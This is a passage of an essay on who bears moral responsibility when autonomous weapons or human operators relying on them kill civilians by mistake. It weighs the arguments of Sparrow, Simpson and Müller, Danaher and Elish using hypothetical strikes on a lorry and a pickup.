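Sparrow's last premise is that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he considers it wrong to use a weapon that typically has this result.

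The argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem to. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. He sees a gap in responsibility only when machines act, in some real sense, for their own reasons. Matthias's argument requires only a machine that learns in use, and an army can largely prevent such learning by freezing the software before each mission. Nobody can predict each mistake a frozen classifier will make, but testers can estimate how often it will make them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time may still be wrong this time. His dismissal seems hasty, because someone who knows that three attacks in 100 will go wrong knows enough to answer for taking the risk.

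### What a commander controls

Suppose a commander uses an autonomous weapon to search a valley for air-defence vehicles. She expects about 20 civilian vehicles to pass, and in tests the weapon mistook one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target. The weapon destroys a farm lorry and kills the driver. The commander didn't choose the lorry and couldn't have foreseen this particular mistake.

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. The commander in this example could have prevented the death by keeping the weapon on the ground. That isn't enough for blame, since a bus company's dispatcher could also prevent every crash by keeping the buses in the depot. Blame also depends on what she could foresee. With 20 vehicles passing, the chance of a wrong attack was about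 2 per cent, and destroying the air defences might justify that risk. If she knew that a nearby offensive would drive 500 vehicles through the valley, the chance was about 39 per cent, and she was recklessly risking other people's lives.

Her superiors may share the blame if they planned the offensive and still ordered the search. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argues that responsibility for autonomous weapons should be shared along the chain of command, as it is for the actions of human soldiers.

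Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't fully answer for them. He concludes that nobody is responsible for the civilians these weapons kill. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the adults who arm children and lead them into battle are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. Their example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. They consider it negligent to give somebody a dangerous task he isn't competent to do. They accept that perhaps nobody is fully responsible when two ten-year-olds commit a murder, if their parents had no reason to expect it and didn't arm them or send them out to fight.

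Sparrow also finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon like a stray shell when its supporters claim it chooses targets well. But a weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery does and still fail at a known rate.

The commander who knew about the offensive can fairly be called negligent, but not one who killed the driver despite using a thoroughly tested weapon in a nearly empty valley, against a target worth the small risk.

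### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller compare a death caused by a military robot's mistake to the collapse of a bridge. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge falls, and so is a driver who takes a seven-ton lorry across despite a five-ton limit. But if the bridge falls after rain that comes once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

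Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would have to set this level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the permitted conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the weapon might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that there can be a gap in blame, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use. Somebody may still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a drug that it was right to sell.

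The comparison with a bridge is imperfect. Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, but enemy civilians never agreed to the weapon, which protects the soldiers of the side using it. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the total number of deaths isn't enough to judge a policy. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another policy cuts deaths to about 11, but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Those people can object that the policy makes them less safe for the benefit of others. Simpson and Müller think a weapon that meets their conditions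 avoids this objection, because enemy civilians become safer too, even if the soldiers who stay at home gain more.

This argument is convincing only if the weapon makes every group of civilians safer. A classifier that mistakes irrigation pipes for launchers might halve the overall risk to civilians in a district but greatly increase the risk to farmers who carry pipes. Those farmers could make the same objection as the million people in Lenman's example.

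### Blaming an army, or a volunteer

An institution may be to blame even when none of its members is. An army has established ways of collecting information, making decisions and correcting them, so it can be at fault for losing information it has collected. For example, the analyst's note about the Minab school may never have reached the staff who approved the target list.

Sparrow's reason for not blaming a robot, that it can't suffer, seems to apply to an army too. But an army can explain its decision, apologise and change its procedures through its officers, who understand what an apology means. This suggests that Sparrow ties responsibility too closely to punishment. Even so, blaming an institution may not satisfy people. Danaher recalls in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and didn't think fines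 for their companies were enough.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. Sparrow's own wording allows this, since he requires only that somebody accept responsibility or be capable of bearing it. A general asked to sign such a promise would have a strong reason to read the robot's test results first, and victims' relatives would know whom to ask for an explanation. But the promise wouldn't make him guilty of anything, just as a false confession doesn't make an innocent man guilty. He also might not be signing freely if refusing would end his career.

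### When people want somebody to punish

Danaher argues that people may want to punish somebody for a robot's actions when nobody deserves it, a mismatch he calls a retribution gap. He cites research suggesting that people want punishment to match a wrongdoer's guilt, and that they will punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. Compensation doesn't close the gap, because an insurance fund can pay a family without anyone being guilty. Danaher says he is not concerned with military cases, but bereaved families seem at least as likely to want punishment after a military strike as after an accident at work.

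No guilty person escapes punishment in such a case, so the gap isn't in itself an injustice. Danaher worries that people might respond to it by choosing a scapegoat or losing respect for the law. His example of a scapegoat is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Because people readily blame robots, a manufacturer could also design one to attract blame that belongs to the company. In one study that Danaher cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing.

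*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the moral intuitions behind the demand for punishment are unreliable. But even if that is true, people may still act on those intuitions, so the risk of scapegoating remains.

### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to the machine may well become the scapegoat. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly protect it by absorbing the blame when it fails.

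One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Managers had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters, one of which clogged on the morning of the accident. A relief valve also jammed open. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency cooling pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. A newspaper headline about two weeks later blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming only them draws attention away from the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

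Sparrow fears a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a death. Elish has the opposite worry, that an operator will receive blame that mostly belongs to other people. A clumsy attempt to close Sparrow's gap can create the problem Elish describes. If an army requires an officer to sign off on every strike but gives her 20 seconds to check each target, it will always have somebody to blame, though she will have had little chance to prevent the mistake.

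Armed forces don't always blame the operator. For example, the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike. Elish's examples come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, where the people harmed or at risk are often fellow citizens. An army that kills foreigners may face less pressure at home to blame anyone, and can protect the operator as well as the system.

### What a person who over-trusts is to blame for

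The operator who approved the strike on the pickup truck made an honest mistake, but she ignored a warning about a conflicting result from a second camera. Sparrow considers a similar case, asking whether a fighter pilot can still be held responsible if his computer wrongly marks another aircraft as friend or foe. The answer depends largely on whether he had a reason to doubt the computer and a way to check it.

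The operator had both, so she was most clearly at fault when she gave approval. Watching a 20-second video after each of the 300 warnings in every 1,000 recommendations would have taken 100 minutes in total and could have prevented up to 15 wrong attacks. That is less than seven minutes per attack if all 15 were prevented, so skipping the check is hard to excuse, though she may not have known these figures. She is to blame for failing to look, which is less serious than choosing to kill farmers.

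If the screen had shown no warning, the operator might still have been at fault for something she failed to do earlier. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous dose because she never read the instructions is to blame for not reading them, even if she sincerely believes the dose is safe. An operator who skipped a briefing on how the software confuses pipes with launchers is in a similar position. But if the army had never tested the software on farm traffic, there would have been no such briefing, and the operator's ignorance wouldn't be her fault.

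Blaming people for earlier negligence is awkward because luck helps determine whether the negligence kills anyone. Suppose two operators skip the same briefing, but only one later comes across a truck carrying a pipe, which the machine mistakes for a weapon, and kills someone. Both were equally careless, so anyone who thinks people deserve blame only for what they control should blame them equally. A commander who accepts this would act on over-trust as soon as she noticed it, without waiting for a death.

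Training can sometimes excuse an operator almost entirely. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had been trained to rely on the system, and most of the blame for their over-trust belongs to the people who trained them. If instructors had told the operator in the pickup case to ignore amber warnings, she could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked this was safe. But that training wouldn't excuse her if the second video was already playing and clearly showed a pipe.

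The operator may be to blame even if her instructors are too. If she, her commander and the designer of the screen could each easily have prevented the strike, each may be fully to blame for not doing so. Danaher worries that when large teams build a robot, each person may bear only a small part of the blame. That worry is more serious when everyone made a small and reasonable contribution to a bad result.

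### The lorry and the pickup compared

These philosophers' positions suggest who would be to blame in the cases of the lorry in the valley and the pickup, though none of them discusses either case.

| Position | An autonomous weapon destroys the lorry | An operator approves the strike on the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if the weapon was still learning and its users couldn't predict or control it | The operator, because she could have checked |
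| Sparrow | The commander, if the weapon resembles artillery; nobody, if it really made its own choice | Unclear, because she relied on a machine's judgement |
| Himmelreich | The commander can be, because she controlled whether the weapon did harm | The commander who set the time limit may share the blame |
| Simpson and Müller | Anyone who failed to set, meet or respect the required reliability; otherwise nobody | The same, including the operator if she skipped a required check |

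In the lorry case, the best answer depends on how much traffic the commander had reason to expect, and the weapon's autonomy does not excuse her if she knew about the offensive. More people are to blame in the pickup case, because the operator had a chance to stop the strike and her commander had made the warnings easy to ignore.

### Whether fewer deaths would outweigh weaker accountability

According to Simpson and Müller's summary, the roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that using autonomous weapons is justified as long as fewer people die than when humans fight. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before it fires, and it doesn't kill out of fear or revenge. Arkin expects machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey disputes this, and there are no published field results to settle the matter.

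Arkin's reasons apply better to panic and cruelty than to mistaken identity. A robot without fear will still attack an irrigation pipe that it has classified as a launcher. In 2015, Simpson and Müller thought that within a decade autonomous weapons might be able to patrol parts of Syria and attack only pickups with heavy guns mounted on the back. Such a weapon could misclassify a long pipe on a truck bed as a gun. Their other examples, such as combat in the air or under water, are more promising because few civilians are present.

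Suppose Arkin is right, and soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, with somebody clearly to blame for 40 of the deaths. Autonomous weapons would kill 60 in the same campaign, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. A civilian who didn't know whether she would be among the dead would have good reason to prefer the weapons, because being able to blame somebody hardly seems to justify 40 more deaths.

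Sparrow could reply that an army wrongs people by killing them without anyone answering for it, even if it kills fewer of them. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow objects that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy fighters. A 2016 response with the same main title argues that accepted weapons are no different. Simpson and Müller similarly point out that few people now consider artillery disrespectful, although it kills many people from a distance. They expect attitudes to robots to change in the same way as people get used to them. This prediction about people's feelings doesn't show that the original objection was mistaken.

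A better argument for accountability is that it can save lives. If nobody has to answer for mistakes, engineers and commanders have less reason to correct them. If the toll of 60 rose by 20 per cent with each campaign, it would pass 100 by the fourth. The weapons might also tempt governments to fight more often. If each attack killed half as many civilians but an army made three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half.

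Nobody can test Arkin's claim without investigating what the weapons hit. After al-Rawi's death, US Central Command couldn't say whether software had helped to choose the target. Without that information, an army can't tell whether its machines kill fewer civilians than its soldiers would. If using the weapons saves lives, it may be worth accepting that nobody deserves punishment for some deaths, but the army would still have to investigate those deaths and publish what it finds.
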